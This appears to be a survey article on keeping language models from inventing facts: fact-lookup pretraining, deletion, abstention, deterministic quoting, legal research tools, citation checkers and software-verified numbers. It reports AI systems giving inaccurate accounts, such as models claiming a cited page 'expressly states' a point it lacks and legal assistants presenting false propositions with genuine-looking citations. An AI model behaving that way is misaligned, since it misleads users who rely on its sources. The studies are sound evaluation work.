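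Annotated training text teaches the model to look up facts. GPT-4o marked the specific facts in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model was then trained to mark the rest of a Wikipedia collection. The marked facts became 54.6 million database entries, each with an entity, a relation and a value (for example, Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769). Wherever one of these facts comes up, the training text includes a lookup call and the returned value.

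Ordinary pretraining applies a penalty, called the loss, whenever the model gives the next token a low probability. Zhao and colleagues remove this penalty for values returned by a lookup, such as a date. The model is therefore not trained to predict the date itself, but it is still trained to write the lookup call and to continue the sentence after receiving the date. During use, the model writes a lookup call, software finds the closest matching entry, and the model continues from the returned value.

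*CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to fit facts into triples. To look up a fact, the model emits a marker, and software uses the model's internal state at that point, a long list of numbers, as the query. The software compares the query with the state stored for each fact in the database and inserts the best-matching fact, a snippet of text copied from the training documents. A database made from Wikipedia alone has about 240 million entries, and one that adds educational web pages has 2.2 billion.

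The software also seems to mark facts fairly thoroughly. In a check of 25 documents, it missed 19 of 723 facts, although only 76% of its annotations were correct in every respect. Some of the faulty annotations leak facts back into training, for example through a question whose wording reveals something the document states later.

Both groups switched off the lookups to test how much of the models' knowledge had moved. The table compares their models with ordinary ones trained on the same text. The biography scores give the share of claims that a reference source supports, and the other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

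| Model and test | Ordinary model | With lookup | Lookup disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 382 million parameters: biographies | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Same model: completing factual statements | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Feldman and colleagues, 360 million parameters: biographies | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |
| Same model: completing factual statements | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Same model: questions about obscure subjects | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
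| Same model: SimpleQA, hard factual questions | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |

Most of the gain disappears without the database, so the models depend on it. But the weights still hold a fair amount of factual knowledge. With lookup disabled, the newer model still completed a third of the factual statements, though a model can presumably guess some of them, such as the profession of a person in the news. Masking names removed much more of this knowledge, but the test conditions differed.

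Even with lookup, about two thirds of the claims in the biographies had no support. The database supplies snippets, but the model writes the sentences and controls when to query the database, so it can invent claims wherever it doesn't run a query. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee factual output. Nothing in the method's design ensures that even the looked-up facts are stated correctly, because the model repeats each snippet in its own text and could get it wrong.

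In practice, the model rarely gets a question wrong after retrieving the right information. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 answers to questions about obscure subjects, of which 45 were wrong. In 32 of those, the model looked something up but received nothing that contained the answer. In 12 it never asked for the right thing, and in one it mishandled a correct snippet. In one of the other errors, the model was asked who wrote *Rage* and retrieved Bob Woodward, who wrote a book with that title, but the question was about Jonathan Kellerman's.

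Another question was who directed a film called *The Photo*. The model first retrieved a cinematographer's name, then described *The Photo* as an American photographic magazine published monthly in Québec from June 1952. It assembled this false answer almost entirely from genuine text, using four retrieved snippets that did not have to come from the same article.

Forcing the model to look something up before answering helps only somewhat. On the full set of 1,399 such questions, it corrected 101 answers and spoiled 63.

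### Deleting a fact

Facts stored in a database are easy to remove. Both groups used a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, and deleted the database entries for 5% of this material. Afterwards, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's behaviour on the deleted facts from that of a model that had never trained on them. The deletion did not harm the model's performance elsewhere. The strongest competing method, which adjusts the model's weights to suppress the facts, also damaged other knowledge.

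Deletion is less complete for real facts. *Position* (2026), a paper on removing data from language models, points out that a model can still give a deleted answer if the same information remains in its permitted data, perhaps as a paraphrase. The paper also warns that a model may give a plausible wrong answer in place of the deleted one.

The lookup models have this weakness. When the newer model finds no close enough match in the database, it reverts to ordinary text generation. Feldman and colleagues intend this to let it answer questions that the database doesn't cover. But after an operator deletes someone's birth date, the model can still make one up instead of abstaining.

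### Whether a model that lacks a fact will say so

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model so that its knowledge of the Harry Potter books is confined to a separate part of the network, which an operator can switch off. Given the first words of the first book, the model continued with Hogwarts and Dudley when that part was on. When it was off, the model wrote an equally coherent continuation with no trace of Harry Potter. Inventing a continuation is harmless in fiction, but in a medical record it would be fabrication.

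Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, tested whether a model's admissions of ignorance are related to the gaps in its knowledge. They trained a 318-million-parameter model only on Classical Chinese, the literary language of pre-modern China, with no later training to make it helpful or honest. They then gave it the openings of accounts of 92 real historical events, 92 invented ones, and 92 real events with a fictional act added.

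The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. It averaged 31 for real events, 75 for invented ones and 133 for the mixtures, so the model's probabilities carried information about which events had happened. Some of the difference may reflect how odd the prompts were, since the researchers wrote them themselves and several involve the art of flying, but the real and invented events still differed clearly.

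None of this showed in the text the model wrote. Given a prompt in which the Han dynasty envoy Zhang Qian returns from India and presents the art of flight, the model began one continuation by reporting that the emperor was greatly pleased. When asked about Bitcoin, it wrote about ritual jades. It used phrases such as "I do not know" in 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of its answers to familiar ones. Chen and colleagues explain this reversal by the conventions of classical texts, where a minister often declares his ignorance before replying in detail. They treat it as only suggestive, because the data come from successive stages of one training run.

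The more solid finding is that answers to unfamiliar questions did not contain significantly more expressions of uncertainty. This held for seven more models in English and Japanese, with up to 1.56 billion parameters. One answer from the largest English model gave Mars a population of about 6.6 billion people. Counting set phrases is a crude way to detect uncertainty, and these models are tiny by current standards. But the result is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument that pretraining favours a plausible guess over not answering.

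Later training can teach a model to abstain, largely regardless of how much it knows. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama invented descriptions of 30% and declined the remaining 31%, while Gemma invented descriptions of nearly 59% and declined fewer than 3%.

Cohen and colleagues also added the knowledgeless models' ability to abstain. In one version, they chose a confidence threshold on practice data and had the model answer only above it. In another, they fine-tuned the model on half of the training questions, tested it on the other half, replaced its wrong answers with "I don't know the answer", and trained it again. On LAMA, 73.6% of the answers that the knowledgeless models then attempted were correct, compared with 52.7% for their twins. This large improvement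 suggests that the knowledgeless models' confidence better predicts whether they are right, but over a quarter of their attempted answers were still wrong.

Holding few facts may even remove a cue that helps a model abstain. Fan and colleagues found that current models are more likely to abstain from questions about an entirely made-up artwork or research paper than about an obscure real one, presumably because they hold enough facts to detect that the made-up item is unfamiliar. If a model receives every painter as PERSON followed by a number, a fictional painter looks the same as a real one. The cue is unreliable even in ordinary models. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist, and found that the largest Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models hallucinated more than some smaller models in the same families.

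### From small models to frontier models

None of the knowledgeless or lookup models has more than 3 billion parameters, and none trained on more than about 100 billion tokens. SmolLM2 1.7B, a small public model that Feldman and colleagues use for comparison, trained on 11 trillion. The experiments show that pretraining can shift facts out of a model's weights while leaving it able to read. It is much less certain that this would make a frontier model invent fewer facts, and there are reasons to expect smaller benefits.

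Small models have the most to gain from a database because they can store the fewest facts themselves. *KARLA* (2026), which trains models to consult a database that the user already has, cites an estimate that a language model can hold about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 360 million parameters could hold 720 million bits, or 3 bits for each of the 240 million entries in the Wikipedia database that Feldman and colleagues built. A birthday alone takes more than 8 bits, so such a model has to look most things up or guess. A model with a trillion parameters could hold over 8,000 bits per entry, enough for a long paragraph. These figures are rough averages, and models store rare facts unevenly.

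Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, provide some direct evidence on scale. They inserted web searches and their results into ordinary training text, and trained models of up to 3.3 billion parameters to write the searches and use the results. The effect was similar to that of removing facts, though they didn't try to remove any. After fine-tuning, their models did worse than ordinary models when given no evidence and better when given some, and they followed the evidence more readily even when it was false.

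When both kinds of model worked from searches written by the same stronger model, those trained to search did better at 400 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but the ordinary model did better at 3.3 billion. Ponkshe and colleagues suggest that larger models have enough stored knowledge and reasoning ability to compensate for the lack of search training. This is a single reversal in one experiment, and the larger model still benefited from search training when each model wrote its own searches. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the trend in small models continues at larger sizes.

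Their work also suggests that a purpose-built store of facts may be unnecessary. When searching comparable text collections, their model matched Feldman and colleagues' model and scored slightly below the older lookup design overall, although it scored higher on six of the eight tests. With a live web search, it beat both.

Ordinary retrieval, the obvious alternative, did better than the lookup model on some tests and worse on others. Feldman and colleagues trained a conventional model on the same text as their lookup model and gave it four retrieved passages per question. It scored 42.5 on TriviaQA, against 36.9 for the lookup model, and completed 86.4% of the factual statements, against 54.5%. The lookup model scored higher on obscure subjects, by 50.6 to 33.9, and on SimpleQA, by 21.7 to 15.3. Combining the two methods gave the best or nearly the best result on every test, so a developer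 wouldn't have to choose between them.

Jackson and colleagues found that larger models answer more questions correctly but don't consistently hallucinate less on the rest, so a frontier developer still has reason to want a model that relies less on memory. The results so far give more support to training the model to abstain and use evidence than to keeping facts out of its weights, since the models with few facts also needed abstention training and still made claims that went beyond their evidence.

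Masking is also much less effective on a model that has already been trained. When Cohen and colleagues continued training an ordinary model on masked text, its recall fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%, compared with 2.9% for a model that had seen masked text from the start. To get the full effect, a developer would have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive stage. The newer lookup design is also hard to maintain, because its database is indexed by the model's internal states. Frontier models go through extensive training after pretraining, which changes those states, and Feldman and colleagues leave open how to keep the index matched to the changed model.

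## Letting the model choose passages but not write them

Keeping facts out of a frontier model would require repeating its pretraining, but a developer can have any existing model choose passages for ordinary software to print. The model then cannot invent a quotation, though it can still choose the wrong passage or misdescribe the right one.

### Deterministic quoting

In 2024 Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, described a design of this kind under the name deterministic quoting. In its simplest form it works as follows:

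1. Software splits the documents into passages, preferably single paragraphs, and gives each one a unique reference, such as its document title and section number.
2. When a question arrives, software retrieves the most relevant passages and puts them in the prompt, each under its reference.
3. The model writes a summary in its own words and gives the reference of each passage it wants to quote.
4. Software looks up each reference in the original collection and inserts the stored text. If a reference matches nothing, the quotation is invalid.
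5. The page shows the inserted text in a blue box with a link to the source, and the model's own words on a white background.

The model reads the passages, so it has access to their facts. The design only keeps the model's version of the wording out of the blue box. Invetech prompts the model to write out each passage in full, and the software then discards that copy in case it contains mistakes.

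Invetech compared this design with an ordinary retrieval system on 60 questions. Every quotation in a blue box was genuine, as the design requires, but about 8% were irrelevant. The model's own text contained hallucinations in about seven answers (12%) with the ordinary system and one (2%) with this design. The design doesn't prevent these hallucinations, but Invetech tells the model in the prompt that it needn't repeat the quotations' content, which may leave it less to get wrong. Invetech developed the method and the sample is small, so the result mainly suggests that the restriction doesn't make answers worse.

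Preparing the passages can be harder than looking them up. The software prints only whole passages, so the relevant sentence is hard to find in a page-long passage, while a very short one may leave out a condition stated just before it. Different passages can also share the same reference. If a hospital keeps several revisions of a protocol with the same title and section numbers, a careless lookup may print a genuine paragraph from an old revision.

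### Other ways to keep quotations exact

Some systems let the model write the quotation and then search for it in the source. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) keeps a quotation only if it occurs as one unbroken string in the cited passage, ignoring differences in spacing and the style of quotation marks and dashes. The quotation must also have at least two words and eight characters, presumably because a long source will contain almost any single word.

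Such a strict rule rejects quotations that join separate pieces of the source, a common and sometimes harmless mistake. In *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026), which collects facts about hospital software from web pages, about one quotation in eleven joined two pieces of a page and dropped the text between them. The model behind *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions about Canadian law, often joined the opening words of a provision to the relevant subparagraph. That can be a legitimate way to quote a statute, so *GRACE* accepts a quotation if all its pieces occur in the act.

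Text left out between two quoted pieces can matter. Suppose a lease reads "The landlord may end this lease, if the tenant agrees in writing, on one month's notice". Joining the first and last pieces makes it look as if the landlord can end the lease without the tenant's agreement. The safer remedy in *Every Edge Needs a Quote* is to print the page's own text from the start of the first piece to the end of the last.

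A check that accepts approximate matches can let through quotations whose meaning has changed. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) scores quotations by similarity and labels any score of 0.8 or higher "exact". If a model drops the "not" from "The patient must not take ibuprofen", the altered sentence scores 0.94 against the original. The formula also compares the quotation with the whole passage, so a perfect quotation that covers less than two thirds of its passage cannot reach 0.8. The paper uses the score for measurement, but if it were used to decide which quotations reach the reader, it would pass dangerous misquotations and block many accurate ones.

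Software can also restrict a quotation as the model writes it, by allowing only tokens that continue an exact run of words in the source. FullCite, the system in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a document's identifier or a quotation, and applies the restriction accordingly. Models that are only told to copy exactly often change a few words.

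This method requires control over how the model picks tokens, which developers who use a model through an online service may not have. Some providers offer a citation feature instead. According to Anthropic's *Citations* documentation, the company's software splits the developer's documents into sentences, and the model outputs citations in a standard format. The software then converts each citation into the cited text and its location. The developer and blogger Simon Willison notes that this handles the difficult parts of deterministic quoting.

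Anthropic has guaranteed that these citations contain valid pointers to the supplied documents. It doesn't guarantee that the cited sentence supports the claim, which the model still writes in its own words, or that every claim has a citation. A prompt that asks for output only in JSON may produce few citations or none. A developer who wants a quotation for every claim has to check for it separately.

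### GopherCite and quotations that don't support the answer

Before ChatGPT was released, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presented GopherCite, a DeepMind system with 280 billion parameters. It sent the user's question to Google Search, read the results, and wrote a short answer followed by a quotation. After brief fine-tuning, the model copied quotations exactly about 75% of the time. Restricting the quotation's tokens to the source text prevented copying errors in the remaining quarter.

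Human raters then judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. An early version, which had the token restriction but no special training, passed both tests on only 21% of a set of questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, even though all its quotations were genuine. Menick and colleagues then trained the model on raters' preferences and had it write many candidate answers, from which a second model chose the best. The pass rate rose to 67% on the Reddit questions and reached 80% on Natural Questions. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions on which its answers scored lowest, the pass rates on the rest exceeded 80% and 90%, respectively.

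In one of the failures, a user asked on which day the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match. GopherCite answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted lines from the poem that contain no date. GopherCite generates its answer first and then selects a quotation to support it. The model that scored the candidates received only the quotation, not the page around it, so it could not penalise a quotation that the next sentence on the page contradicted.

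Support from a quotation also didn't reliably indicate that an answer was true. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, raters found 59% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

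Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a quotation encourages such answers. Few web pages state that Red Bull doesn't give people wings, so the model has little to quote in support of the correct answer. The claim that no US president was an AI researcher is also hard to support with a quotation, because it would take a list of every president's occupations.

### Selecting lines from clinical guidelines

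Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) tested in *SafeLLM* whether a model that selects text can answer questions about an organisation's documents. They also have procedures and staff policies in mind, but their tests used only clinical guidelines. Clinicians wrote 96 questions about short acute-care guidelines from University College London Hospital and 50 about longer ones, mostly on cancer, from an NHS trust in Somerset. GPT-4o mini generated another 500, which experts reviewed, about national guidelines from NICE, the body that advises the health service in England.

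The model chose one guideline from a list, then extracted text from it by one of four methods. The table gives results on the London questions for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in a reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the model recovered.

| Method | What the prompt asks for | Average words | Precision | Recall |
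|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | The fewest sentences that answer the question, copied exactly | 45 | 79% | 83% |
| LINES | The numbers of as many relevant lines as possible | 109 | 54% | 94% |
| JuniorDoc | A draft from memory, then as many guideline sentences as possible that support, extend or correct it | 118 | 42% | 87% |
| Safety | The smallest sufficient set of sentences, each labelled with its role | 45 | 74% | 80% |

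Only the LINES prompt guarantees exact copying, because software rebuilds the answer from the line numbers. The other prompts tell the model to copy exactly, but nothing enforces this.

Ive and colleagues conclude that LINES performed best. It had the highest recall, but COPY was far more precise and scored higher on F1, which combines precision and recall, by 77% to 63%. The prompts also differed in how much text they told the model to select. The paper describes LINES as finding the minimal set of lines, but the printed prompt asks for the maximum and tells the model to include a line when unsure, while COPY's prompt asks for the minimum. The higher recall of LINES may therefore come from the instruction to include more and have little to do with the use of line numbers.

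The study also doesn't show that extraction beats rewriting, despite its subtitle. It didn't test a system that writes freely, and none of its measures isolates altered or invented wording. LINES's text can be shown to be genuine without an experiment, but showing that its answers are more useful than rewritten ones would require one.

Three clinicians among the authors rated the LINES and Safety answers to the London questions. They judged 62.5% of the LINES answers to be just right, compared with 51% for Safety. LINES erred mostly by including too much, and none of its answers had a major omission. Safety had major omissions in 16 answers (16.7%). For example, its answer on treating pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, left out the cardiology follow-up and the drug that protects the stomach from the main treatment. Safety was designed to avoid harm, but its prompt emphasized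 brevity, which probably caused these dangerous omissions.

The clinicians found no major omissions in LINES's answers, which is encouraging, but they rated four of the answers irrelevant. An irrelevant answer presumably omits what the doctor needed, so that count of zero depends on how they classified those four.

Longer documents made it harder to select the right amount. On the NICE guidelines, LINES with GPT-5 mini recovered 94% of the words in the reference answers, but its answers averaged 441 words, compared with 28 for the references. JuniorDoc recovered 92% with an average of 193 words, and it had the highest recall with the two other models tested. JuniorDoc first drafts an answer from the model's stored knowledge, then uses the draft to help search the guideline. The draft may contain inventions, but the final answer should contain only sentences from the guideline. A developer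 could enforce this by having the second stage return line numbers, but Ive and colleagues didn't test that combination.

Shortening a document before the model searches it can remove relevant lines, which the model then cannot select. When software first cut each NICE guideline to about 835 words, the share of medical terms that LINES recovered with GPT-5 mini fell from 94% to 72%. The exact figures may be unreliable, because some columns in the table that reports them duplicate an earlier one.

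### Legal tools sold as hallucination-free

Legal research is a hard test of whether genuine citations are enough, because a real case may not support the point it is cited for. LexisNexis, one of the two dominant US legal publishers, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its assistant, Lexis+ AI. Its rival, Thomson Reuters, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content.

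Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, checked such claims in a preregistered study, publicly fixing their questions and methods before testing. In spring 2024 they asked Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products 202 questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the product declined to answer, didn't address the question or gave no source for a correct answer.

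| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI draws only on articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, which helps to explain why it left so many questions unanswered. Still, nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so the rates don't describe everyday use. The vendors have also updated their products since then.

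Nearly all of the 20 errors that Magesh and colleagues print in detail involve real cases, statutes or articles. Outright inventions were only occasional, as when Westlaw's assistant described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered a real case that a different judge had decided. The link worked, so the answer met the advertised promise in the narrowest sense. The product may not always have met even that promise, because a 2024 report found it citing cases from 2025.

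The causes differed between products. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, while reasoning errors contributed to 61% of those from Westlaw's assistant, often when it had retrieved relevant text. Having software print the quotations would correct neither problem, but it would give readers a better chance of noticing the reasoning errors.

### How a genuine quotation can mislead

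Some of these errors would be obvious if the source's words appeared beside them. Westlaw's assistant wrote that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*. According to the passage it cited, the game's owner had announced this. If a blue box had shown the passage, a careful reader could have caught the mistake in the model's commentary.

An exact excerpt can mislead on its own. Ask Practical Law AI generated the false claim that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed a ban on gun purchases by people under domestic violence restraining orders. The article it cited describes a federal ban on possession but then explains that the Fifth Circuit had struck it down. A system that quoted only the description of the ban would give the same false impression with an exact quotation. Longer excerpts help, and one of the prompts in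 *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a system that answers questions with extracts from research papers, includes instructions to extract the sentences that set up a finding and those that interpret it.

The missing qualification can also be somewhere else entirely. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that cites a federal rule for a 30-day limit on appeals. The rule is real and relevant, but it covers ordinary civil cases, so the answer is too broad. A convicted defendant who relied on it would miss the 14-day deadline. In the London guidelines, a LINES answer about when to discharge a patient with a kidney stone omitted the criteria on the stone's size and position, which were in a separate table.

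Passages also go out of date. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on searching cars as current law and cited the case that had overturned it. A database can flag overruled cases, as Westlaw's does, but a flag helps only if the software uses it well. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's assistant sometimes stated a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that it writes the text first and then suppresses citations to flagged cases, which would leave the false statement in place and remove the reader's best clue that it is wrong.

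### Whether software can catch misused citations

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The paper also mentions that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted relying on unchecked statements from one of Westlaw's AI tools.

In 2025, Vals AI, a benchmarking company, put 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT and three specialist tools. All four were more accurate than a group of lawyers, and LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the specialist tools were better than ChatGPT at citing sources. But Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the test didn't include the market leaders, so the results don't show whether the products that Magesh and colleagues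 tested are now more reliable.

The rate at which general models invent cases hasn't fallen steadily either. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on the same 92 legal drafting tasks. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false, meaning the case didn't exist or had a different name. The rate fell to 1.2% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024 but was 6.6% for GPT-5.1. Software with a complete database could catch all of these by looking up each citation.

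The researchers also built a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts to test whether AI can find false citations. Most come from briefs written before 2022, and the researchers altered citations in half of those. GPT-5, with access to search tools, found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found 63% of the errors, and 76% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Real briefs probably contain fewer errors than these excerpts, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

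Most models found over 80% of the invented cases and mismatched names. GPT-5 also caught 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misrepresented holdings, but only 53% of the wrong page references, partly because free copies of judgments often lack page numbers. Of 132 genuine citations missing from the free database, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% as false and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A lookup can therefore prove that a case exists, but a failed lookup proves that a case was invented only if the database is complete.

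Judging whether a source supports a claim is easier when the checker has the right document. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, asked models to label 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court as supported, refuted or not found. The best models were right up to 97% of the time. They had more trouble recognising missing support than direct contradiction, and sometimes marked a claim as supported when nothing in the full opinion backed it.

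Models can even invent evidence when they check a citation. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), when models wrongly accepted a citation, they claimed about two thirds of the time that the cited page "expressly states" the point, or something similar. Some of the passages that GPT-5 wrongly accepted in the harder cases contained a direct quotation, and in 92% of those the quoted words weren't on the cited page, which a simple text search would have shown.

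## Keeping numbers and calculations outside the model

Software can protect a quotation by copying it from its source, but a figure such as last year's sales growth may have to be calculated first. In designs that protect figures, the model interprets the request, and ordinary software queries the database, does the arithmetic and puts the result into the answer. The last step is easy to neglect, but it matters because a model that retypes the result can still change it.

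### Why the model shouldn't retype the result

*CIFQA* (2026), a system that answers banking questions, does all its arithmetic outside the model. The model identifies what the customer wants, and Python programs look up the interest rate, count the days and deduct the tax. This prevents the model from miscalculating the interest, but the model also writes the reply, so it could still copy a figure wrongly.

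Models can overwrite figures given in their source. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) examined models fine-tuned for finance. Between 87% and 98% of their outputs contained the phrase "operating cash flow of USD", whether or not the source mentioned cash flow. When a source reported that Nvidia had grown by 142%, the output gave growth of 11–14%. The models had learned what figures financial summaries usually contain, and wrote those instead of the figures in the source.

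A model can also run a calculation correctly and still not answer with the result. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents (models that carry out tasks by calling software tools) on 158 multiple-choice questions, using a simulator of water chemistry whose reports can exceed 800,000 characters. In one condition, the software cut the report to a fixed length and pasted it into the prompt. In the other, the agents got a table of contents and chose which lines to read. They computed the correct value about as often in both conditions, but answered with it less often when they had to look it up.

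### From the database to the sentence

With a placeholder, the model doesn't have to retype a number. The investor asked about a company whose sales rose from $400 million to $430 million. The software gives the model a list of available fields, including sales_growth, which the software calculates as the increase divided by the earlier year's sales. The model writes "Sales grew by {sales_growth} last year." The software then replaces the placeholder with 7.5%, so the model never produces the number itself. If the model names a field that doesn't exist, the software has nothing to insert and can reject the sentence.

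In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write summaries of basketball games with placeholders that software filled in from the game data. The models could also write short formulas, such as the sum of two quarters' points, for the software to evaluate. Three of the researchers checked the placeholders in 20 examples and judged that over 99% pointed to the right field. A program that instead matched values in finished summaries to fields in the data was right less than half the time, presumably because many statistics in a game share the same value.

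They also planted errors in some summaries by replacing a statistic with a different one of similar value, and asked 60 people to judge whether each summary was correct. People who could hover over a number to see its source decided 20% faster but were no more likely to find the error. So provenance links may help readers less than one would hope in spotting a genuine number used in the wrong place.

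Moving the arithmetic to software helped most with large numbers. On school mathematics problems with numbers of up to seven digits, GPT-4 solved 64% when it did its own arithmetic and 75% when software evaluated its formulas. Many of the remaining failures came from plausible but wrong formulas.

The placeholder protects the figure, but as Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge, the free text around it can still be false, and their system doesn't stop the model from typing a number directly. A developer could hide the values so that the model can't copy them. But without the sales figures, for example, the model has no basis for choosing between "grew" and "fell", so the software would have to supply the verb as well.

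Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, compared two ways of dividing the work between a model and software in reports on statistical results. In a template design, the model selects the findings and values for a set of slots, and software words them. In their own design, claim-locked reporting, software first builds a list of permitted claims, each with its source, its numbers, the direction of the effect and the strongest wording the evidence allows. The software then prints the numbers and directions, and the model writes only the connecting text.

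For reports on brain scans, repeated runs on the same data shared about 61% of their numbers when using the template and 98.5% when using locked claims. An automatic check found no errors in the template's numbers, so most of the variation came from the model's choice of what to report. Reports on clinical trials were less reliable. The template approach produced harmful invented statistics at a rate of about 2.5%, apparently because the model could fill a slot with a value of its own. Slots prevent this only if the model has to fill them with the name of a record.

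A reviewer also checked whether 120 trial reports from each design gave the effect in the right direction. The template reports reversed it 17 times, the reports the model wrote freely reversed it 14 times, and the claim-locked reports never reversed it. However, the data already included a human-annotated direction for each trial, so the software only had to carry it through to the report. The test shows that software preserves a direction better than a model does, but not that software can work one out.

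### Proof-Carrying Numbers

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), developed at the World Bank, takes a different approach, in which the model types the number and software checks it before display. The system stores each figure as a structured claim with an identifier, an indicator, a country or other entity, a date, a value, a unit and details such as the dataset version. One claim might record that the Philippines' economy grew by 5.7% in 2024. When the model uses this figure, it must wrap the number in a tag containing the claim's identifier.

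The software looks up the identifier and compares the typed number with the stored value. The matching policy can require exact equality, or it can allow rounding or a change of scale, such as writing the number in thousands. It can also allow a margin of error if the text includes a word such as "about".

A tagged number that passes the check gets a "verified" mark, and the reader can hover over it to see the source. One that fails gets a warning beside it. An untagged number appears as ordinary text, so readers need to know that unmarked numbers have not been checked. The software that displays the page draws the marks, so a model cannot fake one by typing a tick.

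In Solatorio's worked example, the World Bank's data service returned growth of 5.69201612823412% and the model wrote 5.69%. The policy required an exact match, so the software put a warning on a correctly rounded figure. The model also wrote that growth was "projected to be" 5.69%, although the record it received doesn't describe the figure as a projection. The software doesn't check such wording, so it would have verified the number if the model had written every digit.

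Looser policies can let wrong numbers through, because the rounding rule, as written, rounds both the typed number and the stored one. If the policy allows rounding to whole numbers, a model could write 6.4% for the Philippines and still get a mark, because 6.4 and the stored 5.7 both round to 6. It would be safer to round only the stored value and require the typed number to equal the result. Better still, the software could discard the typed number and print the stored one in a suitable format, since the tag already identifies the claim.

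A mark guarantees that the number matches the claim in the tag, within the policy, but not that the sentence is about that claim. "Indonesia's economy grew by 5.7% in 2023" would pass if the tag pointed to the Philippines' figure for 2024, although a reader who hovered over the number could notice the mismatch. The system doesn't yet cover figures calculated from several claims, such as ratios. Solatorio reports no measurements of how often models tag their numbers, saying only that early experiments found "reasonable recall".

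### EG-VAR and proofs from data

Many answers depend on several values and some reasoning about them, which a check on individual numbers doesn't cover. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, presents EG-VAR, a system that certifies an answer only with a formal proof that leads from the data to it. The proofs are in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The system has four layers:

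| Layer | What it does | Example: "Which crater has the largest diameter?" |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Run a fixed set of queries and record each query, its source and its result | Find the largest diameter, 78 km, and the name in the same row, Cleopatra |
| Rules for the source | State what the table's entries mean | The "name" column identifies the crater |
| Lean kernel | Checks the proof | Accepts that Cleopatra has the largest diameter |
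| Language model | Chooses queries and proposes an answer with a proof | Requests the largest diameter, then proposes "Cleopatra" |

Only the software that runs the tools, not the model, can record a tool's result. If the kernel rejects a proof, the model receives the error message and tries again. If no attempt succeeds, the system abstains.

Ren tested EG-VAR on 120 unambiguous questions from TableBench, a set of questions about tables. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 107 correctly from the table alone and 114 with the same tools as EG-VAR. EG-VAR answered all 120 correctly.

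The comparison favours EG-VAR, which received each question already translated into a formal statement by language models, while the baselines had only the English. For a question about which "time" had the lowest local magnitude, the baseline with tools gave a time of day, 08:36. The expected answer was a date, 27 November 1954, and the formal statement had already specified the date column. Most of the baseline's other mistakes were wrong counts, sums or averages, and for these the formal statement also specified which rows to include.

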